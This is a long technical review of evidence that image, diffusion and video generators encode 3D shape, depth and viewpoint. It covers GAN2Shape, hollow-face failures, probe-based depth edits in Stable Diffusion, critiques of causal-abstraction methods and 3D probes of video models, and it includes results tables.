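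Pan and colleagues measured the results on BFM, a set of faces rendered from a 3D model, whose true depth is known. They changed the schedule for these faces, running eight rounds on 200 training faces together and then one round on each test face. The depth error ignores overall scale and is in units of 0.01. The second column gives the average error in surface orientation.

| Method | Depth error | Surface direction error |
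|---|---|---|
| Network trained on true depths | 0.419 | 10.83° |
| GAN2Shape | 0.756 | 14.81° |
| Unsup3d | 0.807 | 16.34° |
| GAN2Shape, starting from a flat shape | 1.021 | 20.46° |
| GAN2Shape, without assuming symmetry | 1.023 | 17.09° |
| Unsup3d, without assuming symmetry | 1.334 | 33.79° |
| Average face depth for every picture | 1.978 | 22.99° |

Unsup3d, the rival method, learns depth, colour, viewpoint and lighting from photographs without using a generator. GAN2Shape is only slightly ahead of it, and both methods' main results assume that faces are symmetrical. This assumption helps a lot, because the mirror image of a symmetrical face works as a second view of it. Without the assumption, both methods get worse, but Unsup3d gets much worse. The wider gap is better evidence that StyleGAN2's pictures contribute information about depth.

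The average face depth is easier to beat than it sounds, because one fixed map can't match heads that face different ways. A method can beat it partly by getting the pose right.

The flat start fails because, with every depth at zero, the rotation formula x' = x cos t + z sin t reduces to x' = x cos t. Turning a flat card left or right by the same angle produces the same slightly narrower picture, so the crude views don't show which way to turn the face. Otherwise, the starting shape matters little. An ellipsoid of half the height gave an error of 0.764, and one off-centre by a quarter of the picture's width gave 0.775. The ellipsoid shows roughly how a bulge looks as it turns, and the details of the face come from elsewhere.

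### Where the depth map comes from

Pan and colleagues conclude that GANs trained on flat pictures capture enough 3D knowledge to recover the shapes of many kinds of object. The results support this if "capture" means that the generator's pictures, taken together, constrain a shape. They don't show that StyleGAN2 computes with depth when it generates a face, because the depth map, the viewpoints and the renderer are all part of the fitting procedure, which reconstructs the shape from the generator's outputs.

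Software can also recover the shape of a person's head from an album of photographs of that person, even though the album contains no depth variable. The photographs are consistent with one another because they show the same real head. A generator's pictures might be consistent because it represents a head internally in three dimensions, or because it has learned how features move together across many people's photographs. Vetter and Poggio's blends of example faces work in the second way and never compute depth.

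The third step limits how far w can change, to keep the pictures among natural faces. If w can change too much, StyleGAN2 can reproduce the distortions of the egg. When Pan and colleagues removed their main limit on these changes, the depth error rose from 0.756 to 0.925. So the generator contributes mainly by limiting which pictures count as faces.

*StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) provides the strongest evidence for depth inside StyleGAN. It found a fixed change to the latent code that makes the generator output a depth map of the scene it would otherwise have drawn, such as a bedroom with lamps. The same change works for different scenes, so it can't contain the depth of any particular one, and the generator must be able to produce that depth from the rest of the code. However, the map covers only a single view, and the generator may not use this depth when drawing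 the ordinary picture. GAN2Shape has a similar limit, since its depth map leaves out the back of the head.

### Faces that drift as they turn

Pan and colleagues also tested how well each method keeps a face recognizable as the same person when the head turns. For each method, they turned 100 faces from −20 to +20 degrees, making 20 pictures of each face. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, converts each picture to a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists indicates how different the faces are. The table gives the difference from the front view, averaged over the 100 faces.

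| How the face was turned | Mean difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| HoloGAN | 47.38° | 69.24° |
| SeFa direction | 41.79° | 60.73° |
| GANSpace direction | 41.17° | 58.93° |
| StyleGAN2 pictures, guided by GAN2Shape | 39.85° | 57.21° |
| Rendered from GAN2Shape's recovered shape | 28.93° | 43.02° |

These angles measure the difference between lists of numbers, not how far the head turned. The last row is a baseline for the others because the renderer turns one fixed shape with one fixed set of colours, so the person can't change. The ArcFace difference is still 29 degrees, which is roughly the effect of the turn alone. The difference for the generator's pictures is about 11 degrees larger, even along the path found with GAN2Shape, which suggests that StyleGAN2 changes the face as well as turning it.

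HoloGAN does worst, although rotation is built into it. Its early layers turn a block of three-dimensional features, and its later layers convert the result into a picture, which can show a different person. HoloGAN is also a different generator from the rest, so this structure may not be the whole explanation.

The range of angles is narrow. At 20 degrees, the gap between the toy head's eyes shrinks only from 0.70 to 0.66, and hardly anything on the face becomes hidden. Blending familiar views works best under these conditions, so a generator should do well here whatever method it uses.

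Larger head turns are a more revealing test. In *Lifting 2D StyleGAN for 3D-Aware Face Generation*, Shi, Aggarwal and Jain (2020) trained a second generator to copy StyleGAN2 while producing a depth map, surface colours, viewpoint and lighting, which a renderer combines into an image. They used StyleGAN2 to generate extra views of each face for training. Changing StyleGAN2's code turned heads convincingly over a modest range but failed at larger angles, which are rare in the training photographs. The copy could reach those angles because its renderer applies the same geometry at every angle.

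If StyleGAN2 had a full head and a working rotation inside it, its own turns should have extended in the same way. Their failure to do so is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive, since a long step along the pose direction may also push the code outside its normal range. Shi and colleagues also found that the depth maps came out flat when they required StyleGAN2's views to match the requested angle and lighting exactly, because the generator hadn't turned the heads to that angle and couldn't vary the lighting enough. They solved the problem by estimating the angle and lighting from each picture instead, as GAN2Shape does.

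For objects in general, Liu and Liu report that views from a GAN often have local distortions that make shape or texture inconsistent. Their reconstruction method includes a network that estimates which parts of each view are unreliable.

### Generators with a solid head built in

Other researchers build the three-dimensional structure into the generator. Several generators from 2020 onwards produce a radiance field, in which a network gives a density and a colour for each point in space. A renderer takes a camera position and adds up the colours along each line of sight. The latent code sets the shape, the camera position is the viewpoint, and the renderer combines them, so the design includes all three parts of a three-dimensional representation. The discriminator still receives only flat pictures.

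This leaves room for a good picture of a badly wrong head. *pi-GAN* (2020) reports that its generator sometimes made a hollow face, like a mask from the inside. The toy head shows why nobody could tell from the pictures. Change the depth of every point from z to −z and turn the head the opposite way:

x cos(−t) + (−z) sin(−t) = x cos t + z sin t

Every feature appears where it was before. The two heads differ only in perspective and in which parts hide others, and those differences are slight when the head never turns far. *pi-GAN* attributes the failure to the narrow range of poses in training. *CAMPARI* (2021) reports the same problem and describes the inward-facing face as an equally valid solution.

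Telling the discriminator where the camera was helps it detect hollow heads, because they turn the wrong way. Chan and colleagues did this in their generator, EG3D, using camera positions estimated from the photographs. Without that information, EG3D drew heads as flat textures on a plane. Positions with random errors three times as large as the normal spread of camera positions were still enough to restore solid heads.

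Giving the camera position to the generator as well caused a different failure. Chan and colleagues wanted EG3D to reproduce the link between smiling and facing the camera during training, so that they could hold it constant afterwards. But when the generator always received the true position, it made a flat card angled towards the camera. The card looked fine from that position, and became obvious only when they froze the position given to the generator and moved the camera. In effect, EG3D had learned a view-based representation inside a format meant for solids. They fixed this by giving the generator a random position instead of the true one half the time.

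Chan and colleagues also measured the smile problem in EG3D by moving the camera around a generated face and recording how much its smile varied. The variation should be close to zero. In the basic version, the standard deviation was 0.069, because layers that sharpen the final picture could alter the expression. With both of their corrections, it fell to 0.031.

EG3D still gave some faces hollow eye sockets, which make the eyes seem to follow the viewer. The views are consistent with one another because the hollow sockets are part of the shape, so fitting one head to every picture would leave little error and miss the fault. *Next3D* reduces the fault by adding a template head with rotating eyeballs, which separates gaze from the turn of the head. Inspecting the geometry revealed a concave forehead in *Generative Multiplane Images* (2022), which adapts StyleGAN2 to produce 3D content.

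According to *BallGAN* (2023), EG3D's pictures also become distorted at wide angles, starting at about 60 degrees, where the ears begin to disappear. By 90 degrees the cheeks do too. Much of the surface EG3D generates is a wall behind the face, which gets in the way when the camera moves to the side.

Colour can hide a bad shape even at ordinary angles. *A Shading-Guided Generative Implicit Model for Shape-Accurate 3D-Aware Image Synthesis* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that neighbouring parts of an object often have nearly the same colour. Moving a patch of cheek slightly forwards or backwards therefore hardly changes the picture. The problem is worse if a point can have a different colour for each camera. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) explains that almost any shape can then reproduce the photographs, because a point in the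 wrong place can still show every camera the right colour.

Pan and colleagues address this in their generator, ShadeGAN, by lighting each head from random directions during training. Painted-on colour can hide a dent, but the dent produces a false shadow when the light moves. To measure the shapes, they trained a new network on each generator's pictures and depth maps, then tested its depth estimates on BFM. GRAF is another radiance-field generator. The row for GAN2Shape repeats its earlier result, so the comparison with it is approximate.

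| Generator | Depth error | Surface direction error |
|---|---|---|
| GRAF | 1.857 | 26.60° |
| pi-GAN | 0.727 | 20.09° |
| ShadeGAN | 0.607 | 14.52° |
| GAN2Shape, using StyleGAN2 | 0.756 | 14.81° |

GRAF represents the head explicitly in 3D, but its depth error is barely below the 1.978 that comes from using the average face depth every time. pi-GAN is about as accurate as GAN2Shape on overall depth, but its surfaces are rougher. A 2D generator's images can therefore give a more accurate face shape than some explicitly 3D generators do.

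## Depth inside a text-to-image model, and what happens when it is altered

Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model from 2022, is a diffusion model, so it builds a picture over many steps rather than in a single pass like a GAN. It works on a compressed version of the picture, a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. During training, its main network received captions, along with grids from real pictures mixed with varying amounts of random noise, and learned to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it. The early steps mostly settle the layout, and the later ones add fine texture. A separate network then expands the finished grid into 512 by 512 pixels. A researcher can interrupt the process partway, change some activations and let it continue.

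### Depth before there is a picture

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) ran the first clear test of whether a text-to-image model uses an internal description of a scene's depth. They chose the first version of Stable Diffusion, whose training included no depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures, each from a different prompt and in 15 steps. They removed offensive content, visibly corrupted pictures (about 10 per cent), pictures without depth such as black-and-white comics, and pictures with no identifiable foreground object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 pictures to fit probes and the other 371 to test them.

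A generated picture has no real scene behind it, so it has no true depths. Chen and colleagues therefore used two other networks to label the finished pictures. MiDaS estimates the relative depth of each pixel, and TRACER marks the objects that stand out from the background.

The probes take their input from Stable Diffusion's 16 self-attention layers, in which every position in the grid exchanges information with every other. Each layer produces a list of 320 to 1,280 numbers at each position. The depth probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the same weights at every position, so the probe itself can't compare one part of the picture with another. Chen and colleagues fitted separate probes for each layer at each step.

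The foreground score is twice the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. The depth error is on a relative scale, so it is useful only for comparisons.

| Activations that the probe read | Foreground overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Same network with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
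| Compression network, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Compression network, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The scores for random weights are the best from any layer, while those for the trained network are averages, so the comparison, if anything, understates the difference. The last two rows are for the network that converts between pictures and compressed grids. A linear probe could hardly read depth from that network, even at the end, so the main network seems to compute depth rather than just pass it along.

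Most of the signal is present by step 5, when the decoded picture still looks like noise to a person. In one example, the probe had found the layout of a hotel room by step 5, but MiDaS couldn't recover it from the partial picture until step 11. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because MiDaS was trained on clean photographs. The prompt and the starting noise determine the final picture, so the information needed to work out the layout exists from the first step. The probes show that the network has put it into an easily readable form by step 5. This fits the training task, because predicting the noise in a grid amounts to predicting the clean picture underneath.

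### Moving the foreground

To find out whether Stable Diffusion uses these codes, Chen and colleagues used their probes to alter the activations:

1. Take the foreground region of a finished picture and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically.
2. Generate the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise. At a chosen layer, compare the probe's prediction with the shifted region.
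3. Compute the gradient of the mismatch, which gives the effect on it of a small increase in each activation. Adjust the activations in the direction that reduces the mismatch, without changing the probe, until its prediction matches the shifted region.
4. Pass the altered activations to the next layer and continue generating.

The gradient is simple for a linear depth probe. Let h be the activations at one position, w the probe's weights and d the depth that the probe should report. Ignoring the constant term and the enlargement of the probe's output to full size, the squared mismatch is (w·h − d)², and its gradient is 2(w·h − d)w. Every adjustment is then a multiple of w, and the smallest one that works is

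h' = h + (d − w·h) w / |w|²

With w = (3, 4) and h = (1, 1), the probe's output is 7. To change the output to 2, the formula subtracts (0.6, 0.8) from h, which leaves (0.4, 0.2). Chen and colleagues followed the same logic, but they used an optimiser that rescales the adjustment for each number, so their changes did not lie exactly along w.

The only goal of this procedure is to change the probe's output, and it doesn't use the resulting picture. If the foreground then appears in the new place, later parts of the network must respond to the change.

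To move the foreground, Chen and colleagues altered layers in the second half of the network during the first five steps. To change depth, they shifted the whole depth map in the same way and altered all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. Altering more steps made little difference, and altering only late steps didn't move the foreground effectively.

They tried five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures. The new foreground's overlap with the intended region had a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. The original score is well above zero because a large object overlaps its own shifted outline. For example, a square 330 pixels wide would score about 0.46 after moving 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The median depth error fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

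These baselines come from unaltered pictures, so they don't show what an equally large change in a random direction would do. But a random change would be unlikely to put the object where the researchers had specified, so the result is good evidence that Stable Diffusion uses these codes when it generates pictures.

### Why a shift is not a turn

An object's part of the depth map can slide across the picture with it unchanged, but when a head turns, its depths change and different surfaces become visible. Chen and colleagues' edits required neither change, and a flat cardboard cut-out could move across the scene in the same way.

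The foreground result doesn't require depth, since a code for the main object's location would be enough. The depth result is more specific, but a shifted depth map also contains the shifted outlines of the objects. The network could reduce the error by moving the objects, without using the exact distances.

In a smaller experiment that addresses this problem, Chen and colleagues copied an object's depths to another part of the map, then gradually increased the copy's distance. A second object appeared in the picture and looked further away as its assigned distance grew, sometimes because it became blurred. This is better evidence that the network uses distance as well as position. However, the researchers edited the maps by hand and shrank the copied shape to match perspective, so the network didn't have to work out how size changes with distance. They also reported only examples, without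 a measured result.

The same method could perhaps produce a turned head if someone gave it the depth map of one. This would show that the network can draw a face to fit a given surface, but the person who made the map would have done the turning. In a test of a full object model, the researcher would change only the angle, and the network would have to work out the new depths and the parts that had been hidden. Ding's attempt to change the camera direction in PixArt-α was closer to this test, but the view did not turn. PixArt-α is a different network, so its failure doesn't show that Stable Diffusion would fail too.

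A depth map mixes shape and viewpoint, so Chen and colleagues didn't find a separate code for either. Their result fits El Banani and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion's activations are consistent within one view but no longer match an object's parts across views when the camera moves far.

### Surfaces, shadows and hidden parts

*A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of scene properties. The researchers marked pairs of regions in real photographs and trained linear classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about each pair, using the difference between the two regions' average activations. For Stable Diffusion, which needs a noisy input, they first added some noise to each photograph.

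The table gives the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a pair whose answer is yes above a pair whose answer is no. Guessing would score 50%.

| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one further away? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Are they on the same flat surface? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
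| Does one rest on the other? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 |
| Are they on perpendicular surfaces? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 |
| Are they parts of one object, separated by something in front? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Are they the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 |

The near-perfect scores for depth come from an easy question, which compared only regions whose average depths differed clearly. OpenCLIP scored 99.2 on it, although a similar network did much worse than the others on El Banani and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel depth test. The question about separated parts is more relevant to solid objects, because the network must treat two visible pieces as one thing that continues behind an obstacle. This was one of Stable Diffusion's weakest results. Zhan and colleagues note that either the network models this property poorly or a linear classifier isn't enough to extract it.

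DINOv2, which doesn't generate pictures, does about as well as Stable Diffusion overall. These scores therefore show what networks learn from large numbers of photographs, but not what a generator uses to draw. The study also didn't test an untrained network for comparison.

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, used a different method to extract information from several kinds of generator. They added small adapters to each network and trained the adapters until the network produced a map of the scene instead of the usual picture. They recovered maps of depth, the direction each surface faces, surface colour without the lighting, and shading. They did not change the final stage, which normally produces the picture.

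If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W, an adapter changes the output from Wa to Wa + BCa, where B and C are long, thin matrices. A matrix W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million weights, while B and C together contain 16,000 at the setting Du and colleagues usually used. Their adapters increased the number of weights in Stable Diffusion by 0.17 per cent, and the original weights stayed fixed.

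With 4,000 training examples, the adapted Stable Diffusion estimated surface directions in real photographs with a median error of 12.5 degrees. A specialised network trained on more than 12 million examples had a higher median error, 13.4 degrees, but a slightly lower mean error. The method failed when Du and colleagues put the same adapters into an untrained copy of Stable Diffusion, so the adapters evidently rely on something the generator has already learned.

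The method also worked on three face generators. Their average errors in surface direction were 20.0, 16.9 and 15.3 degrees, and the generators that made better pictures had smaller errors. Three generators with different designs can't establish a general rule, but successive versions of Stable Diffusion showed the same trend, which is some reason to expect newer generators to contain good surface maps too.

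A simple linear probe did much worse, with a mean error of 28.5 degrees after 4,000 examples, compared with 20.3 for the adapters. Giving it 16,000 examples barely helped. Du and colleagues suggest that the information is spread throughout the network, so a probe on one layer can't recover it. But adapters in many layers can also change how the network processes the picture, so they may compute part of the answer. The experiment shows that a small adjustment is enough to get surface maps out of these networks, but Du and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how the generators use this information to produce images.

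### An invented word for the camera position

Each of these maps shows a scene from a single viewpoint. In *Viewpoint Textual Inversion*, Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2023) tried to change the viewpoint through the text prompt. Stable Diffusion converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the main network uses the processed prompt at every step. A researcher can therefore search for an embedding that changes the picture in the desired way, even if it doesn't correspond to a real word.

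Burgess and colleagues trained a small network to turn a camera position into such an embedding, which they put in front of a phrase like "a photo of a statue". They took a few photographs of one scene from known positions, added noise to them and had Stable Diffusion predict the noise. Training adjusted only the small network, so that its embedding helped the model reproduce each photograph from the right position.

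After training on six photographs of an object, Burgess and colleagues entered new camera positions. For positions between those of the photographs, the generated views looked right. For positions outside that range, the object was still recognisable but faced the wrong way. The researchers argue that six photographs are too few to teach a new mechanism for controlling viewpoint, so the invented word must work through one that Stable Diffusion already has.

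That is plausible, but blending could also explain the result. The small network could learn an embedding that describes each photograph and move smoothly between them. Stable Diffusion would then produce in-between images without needing a viewpoint code that applies to other scenes. The failure outside the range fits this explanation, although the small network may just produce bad embeddings for camera positions unlike those in its training. The word also didn't work for other scenes, because it had come to represent the object in the photographs as well.

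To separate viewpoint from content, Burgess and colleagues trained on 88 scenes at once. Each scene had its own invented word, and a single network shared by all the scenes produced the word for viewpoint. The scene word, the viewpoint word and the generator that combines them match the three parts of a three-dimensional representation quite closely.

The shared word partly transferred. Adding it before "a brown teddy bear" changed the side from which the bear appeared, even though the training photographs included no bears. But the new pictures also had backgrounds like those in the training set. In a second test, Burgess and colleagues learned a scene word from a single photograph of a new object and combined it with various viewpoint words.

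These views looked realistic but weren't very accurate. On a measure of how different two pictures look, they scored 0.378 against 0.421 for the best rival method, where lower is better. On a pixel-by-pixel measure, where higher is better, they scored 10.9 decibels against 16.5 for the best rival, which means roughly 3.6 times the squared error. Burgess and colleagues report mistakes in the exact pose and the details of objects. They didn't check whether one solid object could explain all the generated views, so the evidence for a viewpoint code is stronger than the evidence for a fixed shape.

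*Zero-1-to-3* (2023) also used Stable Diffusion to draw objects from new viewpoints, but trained the model itself for the task. Burgess and colleagues note that this took more than 100,000 scenes. With that much training, it is hard to tell what was already in the original model and what the later training added.

There is less evidence about current image generators. Stable Diffusion's first two versions date from 2022, and the trend Du and colleagues found concerns surface maps, not viewpoint. A better generator might have a more general viewpoint code, or just better pictures of each view.

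### Can a flexible mapping find anything it looks for?

A more general objection to training a second system to find a code applies to causal abstraction, a family of methods for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm works out a head's angle and then draws the head at that angle. A researcher runs the network on two heads and copies the supposed angle code from the first run into the second. If the network follows the algorithm, it should draw the second head at the first head's angle.

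The angle may not have its own set of activations, so the researcher trains a reversible mapping from the activations to new variables. The goal of training is for a swap of one of these variables between the two runs to produce the output that the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes trivial if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable mapping exists between any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that the activations preserve all the information in the input, that for each possible output there are activations that produce it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

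With heads, for example, a sufficiently complicated mapping could identify the input from the activations, work out the head's angle itself, and choose new activations that happen to make the network draw the required picture. The swap would then succeed even if the network had never computed an angle.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. With a complicated mapping, swaps matched the proposed algorithm 100 per cent of the time, even in networks with random weights. The complicated mapping also worked on small models that never learned the task. A linear mapping gave a near-perfect match only after the model had learned the task.

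Chen and colleagues' experiment is better protected against this problem because their probes are linear and were trained only to predict depth and foreground. The training did not reward changes to the picture, so it could not select for activations that would make an edit succeed.

But linearity isn't a complete safeguard, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026). Suppose a language model has a code for whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−3) or a woman (+3), and another for whether the verb should be singular (−1) or plural (+1). Only the second affects the verb. A linear mapping can add the two codes to form one variable. Copying that variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both codes by 3, so the verb code goes from −1 to 2 and the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because the mapping combined the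 two codes.

Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In an image generator, a search could connect a camera code that the network doesn't use to another code that changes the picture. A probe trained only to read depth is less likely to do this, but it could still mix several codes, since depth, foreground and position in the picture are often correlated.

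In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a direct reply to the 2025 theorem, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the mathematics. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping gives control over the network's behaviour. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases that were not used to find the mapping.

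Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as when the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. If the child has learned a general method, the method should also work with pictures of arrows instead of faces. Sutter and colleagues make a similar point about their own result. When they trained a complicated mapping on one set of names and tested it on different names, it failed.

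Chen and colleagues' edits pass a basic version of this test, since they worked on 371 pictures that were not used to fit the probes. Burgess and colleagues' viewpoint word only partly passes. A stronger test would fit the mapping on some people and a few angles, then use it to turn other people's heads to new angles.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss the requirement that it be possible for a representation to be wrong. If Stable Diffusion draws a chair with one leg impossibly far forward, and its representation of depth guides the drawing, that representation should contain the same mistake during the early steps. The corrupted pictures that Chen and colleagues removed from their collection might have helped test this, though the labels would have needed more care because MiDaS is less reliable on such pictures.

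## Video and view-synthesis models: shared geometry and transferable viewpoints

Video allows a stricter test than a single picture, because a tester can check whether the activations for all the frames fit one set of 3D coordinates. A network can get the depth right in every frame without connecting the frames in this way.

Suppose a video shows the toy head from the front and then turned 45 degrees to the right. In the second frame, the tip of the nose is at x' = 0.85 and z' = 0.85. To place that point in the coordinates of the first frame, the network or the probe has to undo the turn:

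x = x' cos t − z' sin t

z = x' sin t + z' cos t

With t = 45°, this gives x = 0 and z = 1.2, which is where the nose was in the first frame. If the turn is wrongly estimated as 35°, the result is x = 0.21 and z = 1.18. The combined head then has two noses about 0.21 apart, even though both depth maps are perfect. To pass, the network or the probe has to estimate both the surfaces and the change in viewpoint between frames.

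### One set of coordinates for four frames

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, ran this test on several video models, most of them diffusion-based video generators. They added some noise to a real video, ran a single denoising step with each generator, keeping its weights fixed, and recorded the activations of one layer. The experiment therefore measures what a generator encodes about a video it is given, rather than one it is generating.

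The probe takes the activations for four frames, which are the first frame and three others at least five frames apart. It is a small transformer with four blocks. In each block, positions exchange information within their own frame and then across all four frames. The probe predicts three things:

- the 3D position of every visible pixel, in the coordinates of the first frame;
- a depth map for each frame;
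- the position and direction of the camera in each frame, relative to the first.

The reference answers came from VGGT, a network built for 3D reconstruction, which received all the frames instead of four. The scores therefore measure agreement with VGGT, including any of its mistakes.

Two other networks, DINOv2 and Fast3R, serve as reference points. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the probe must do any alignment between frames. Fast3R was trained on 3D data to predict the same kind of point positions, so it should do well.

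Huang and colleagues used about 11,000 videos from CO3Dv2, in which the camera circles a single object, and 6,000 from DL3DV, which shows larger and more cluttered scenes. They kept a tenth of each collection for testing. The point errors below are average distances, multiplied by ten, after correcting for overall scale and position. The camera score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score requires getting both the rotation and the direction of movement right, with tolerances up to 30 degrees.

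| Network | CO3Dv2 points | CO3Dv2 camera | DL3DV points | DL3DV depth error | DL3DV camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether | 0.501 | 0.571 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.284 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
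| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

WAN2.1-14B, an open video generator, comes close to Fast3R on the single objects in CO3Dv2 and beats it on the larger scenes in DL3DV. The order probably changes because Fast3R had trained on CO3Dv2 but not on DL3DV. Even so, the probe recovered better 3D information about unfamiliar scenes from a network trained to generate videos than from one trained specifically for 3D.

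On DL3DV, DINOv2 has a lower depth error than three of the video models but by far the highest point error. The probe can recover the surfaces in each frame but fails to align them across frames.

Huang and colleagues also compared three layers and four noise levels in each generator. The middle layers always gave the best results, at a low noise level but not the lowest. They suggest that the last layers specialise in producing the picture, and that denoising is too easy to be informative when there is hardly any noise.

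Larger models did not always do better. WAN's point error was 23 per cent lower with 14 billion weights than with 1.3 billion, but CogVideoX's was 2 per cent higher with 5 billion than with 2 billion. The larger WAN also trained on additional high-quality video, so its improvement may not come from size. Training on 3D tasks had mixed results. Aether is a version of CogVideoX trained on such tasks, mostly with large synthetic scenes from games and simulators. It did better than CogVideoX on DL3DV and slightly worse on CO3Dv2.

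The WAN activations were also useful for 3D reconstruction. Huang and colleagues trained VGGT from scratch on these two collections, once with its usual DINO-based image features and once with WAN's frozen activations. Using WAN's activations reduced the point error on DL3DV from 2.751 to 1.034. The WAN version typically needed less than a tenth of the 3D training data to match the DINO version.

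### What the probe works out for itself

The probe exchanges information across frames, so it could match points and align the frames without help from the video model. DINOv2's scores give a rough idea of how much alignment the probe can do alone. The camera score of 0.508 on CO3Dv2 is well above zero, so the probe can evidently do a fair amount when the camera circles one object. It does much less on DL3DV, which makes WAN's lead there more impressive.

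WAN's lead in 3D prediction can't be due only to its activations making it easier to recognise the same point in two frames. Huang and colleagues tested this by matching points across views directly, without a probe. DINOv2 matched them better than the video generators did, yet its 3D predictions were worse.

They argue that matching is a biased way to compare 3D structure across different types of network. The noise added to a generator's input makes its activations differ between two pictures of the same point, and some activations in video models may also follow local motion. This is a reason for caution about El Banani and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion matches points poorly across large changes in viewpoint. But noise should also affect matching across small changes, where Stable Diffusion did slightly better than DINOv2.

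Huang and colleagues also repeated the test with a weaker probe. Halving the probe's width did not change the ranking of the four networks they tested on DL3DV. The point error rose by 25 per cent for WAN, 19 per cent for DINOv2, 12 per cent for Fast3R and 8 per cent for V-JEPA. WAN still ranked first, but its greater dependence on probe size suggests that its geometry is harder to extract than Fast3R's.

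Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?*, varied the number of blocks in a nearly identical probe. Cutting it from four blocks to one raised WAN's point error only from 1.19 to 1.26 (again multiplied by ten). A single block still exchanges information across frames once, but it has much less capacity for a long calculation.

They also tested ten vision-language models, which are language models that can take pictures as input. These averaged 0.330 on the camera score, compared with 0.527 for eight versions of video generators. This comparison somewhat favours the generators because they received 76 frames and the vision-language models only 20. The vision-language models were much better at identifying which objects were present.

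A stricter test prevents the probe from comparing frames. In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) subtracted one frame's activations from another's and tried to predict the camera's movement from the difference, using the same weighted sum everywhere in a scene. This failed for nearly every network, including DINOv2 and VGGT, which did worse than always guessing the average movement.

Subtracting one frame's activations from another's predicted camera movement much better when a small network first transformed each frame's activations separately. With DINOv2, the predictions then accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in camera movement, averaged over three rooms. The method did worse in new rooms, and even after training on 200 rooms, it beat guessing the average in only about half of 31 unfamiliar ones. These activations therefore encode some information about camera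 movement, but it is mixed with information about the contents of the room.

Their results also complicate the claim that video training is what matters. In a test that needed no training, they checked whether frames with similar activations came from nearby camera positions, and DINOv2 did clearly better than three video models. Those three did not include WAN or Open-Sora, however, and another video model, V-JEPA 2.1, was among the strongest on average in the test with the small network.

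### Taking a viewpoint from one scene to another

All these probes read geometry out of a network, but the network may not use that geometry to generate images. *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable* (Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann, 2025) proposes a test that avoids this problem. The test takes the viewpoint code that a model extracted from one scene, applies it to another, and checks whether the camera moves in the same way.

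The test suits models that learn view synthesis from videos without information about where the camera was. Such a model has a pose encoder, which turns the frames into viewpoint codes, and a renderer, which combines a viewpoint code with information about the scene to draw a picture. During training, the model learns to redraw frames that are withheld from the part that builds the scene. The pose encoder still receives these frames, because the renderer needs their viewpoint codes to redraw them.

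To redraw hidden frames, the model only needs codes that work within one video. Mitchel and colleagues ask for more. If the camera makes the same movement in A and B, then

Render[scene B, pose A] = target B

where target B is the picture that the camera would really take in B after that movement. In terms of the three parts of a three-dimensional representation, this tests whether the viewpoint code means the same thing everywhere and whether the combining step obeys it.

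Two real videos seldom have exactly the same camera movement, so there is usually no target picture to compare with the model's output. Mitchel and colleagues therefore measure True Pose Similarity. They use VGGT to estimate the camera's path in the original frames from A and in the model's generated frames of B, then compare the two paths. They use VGGT only for scoring, not for training their model.

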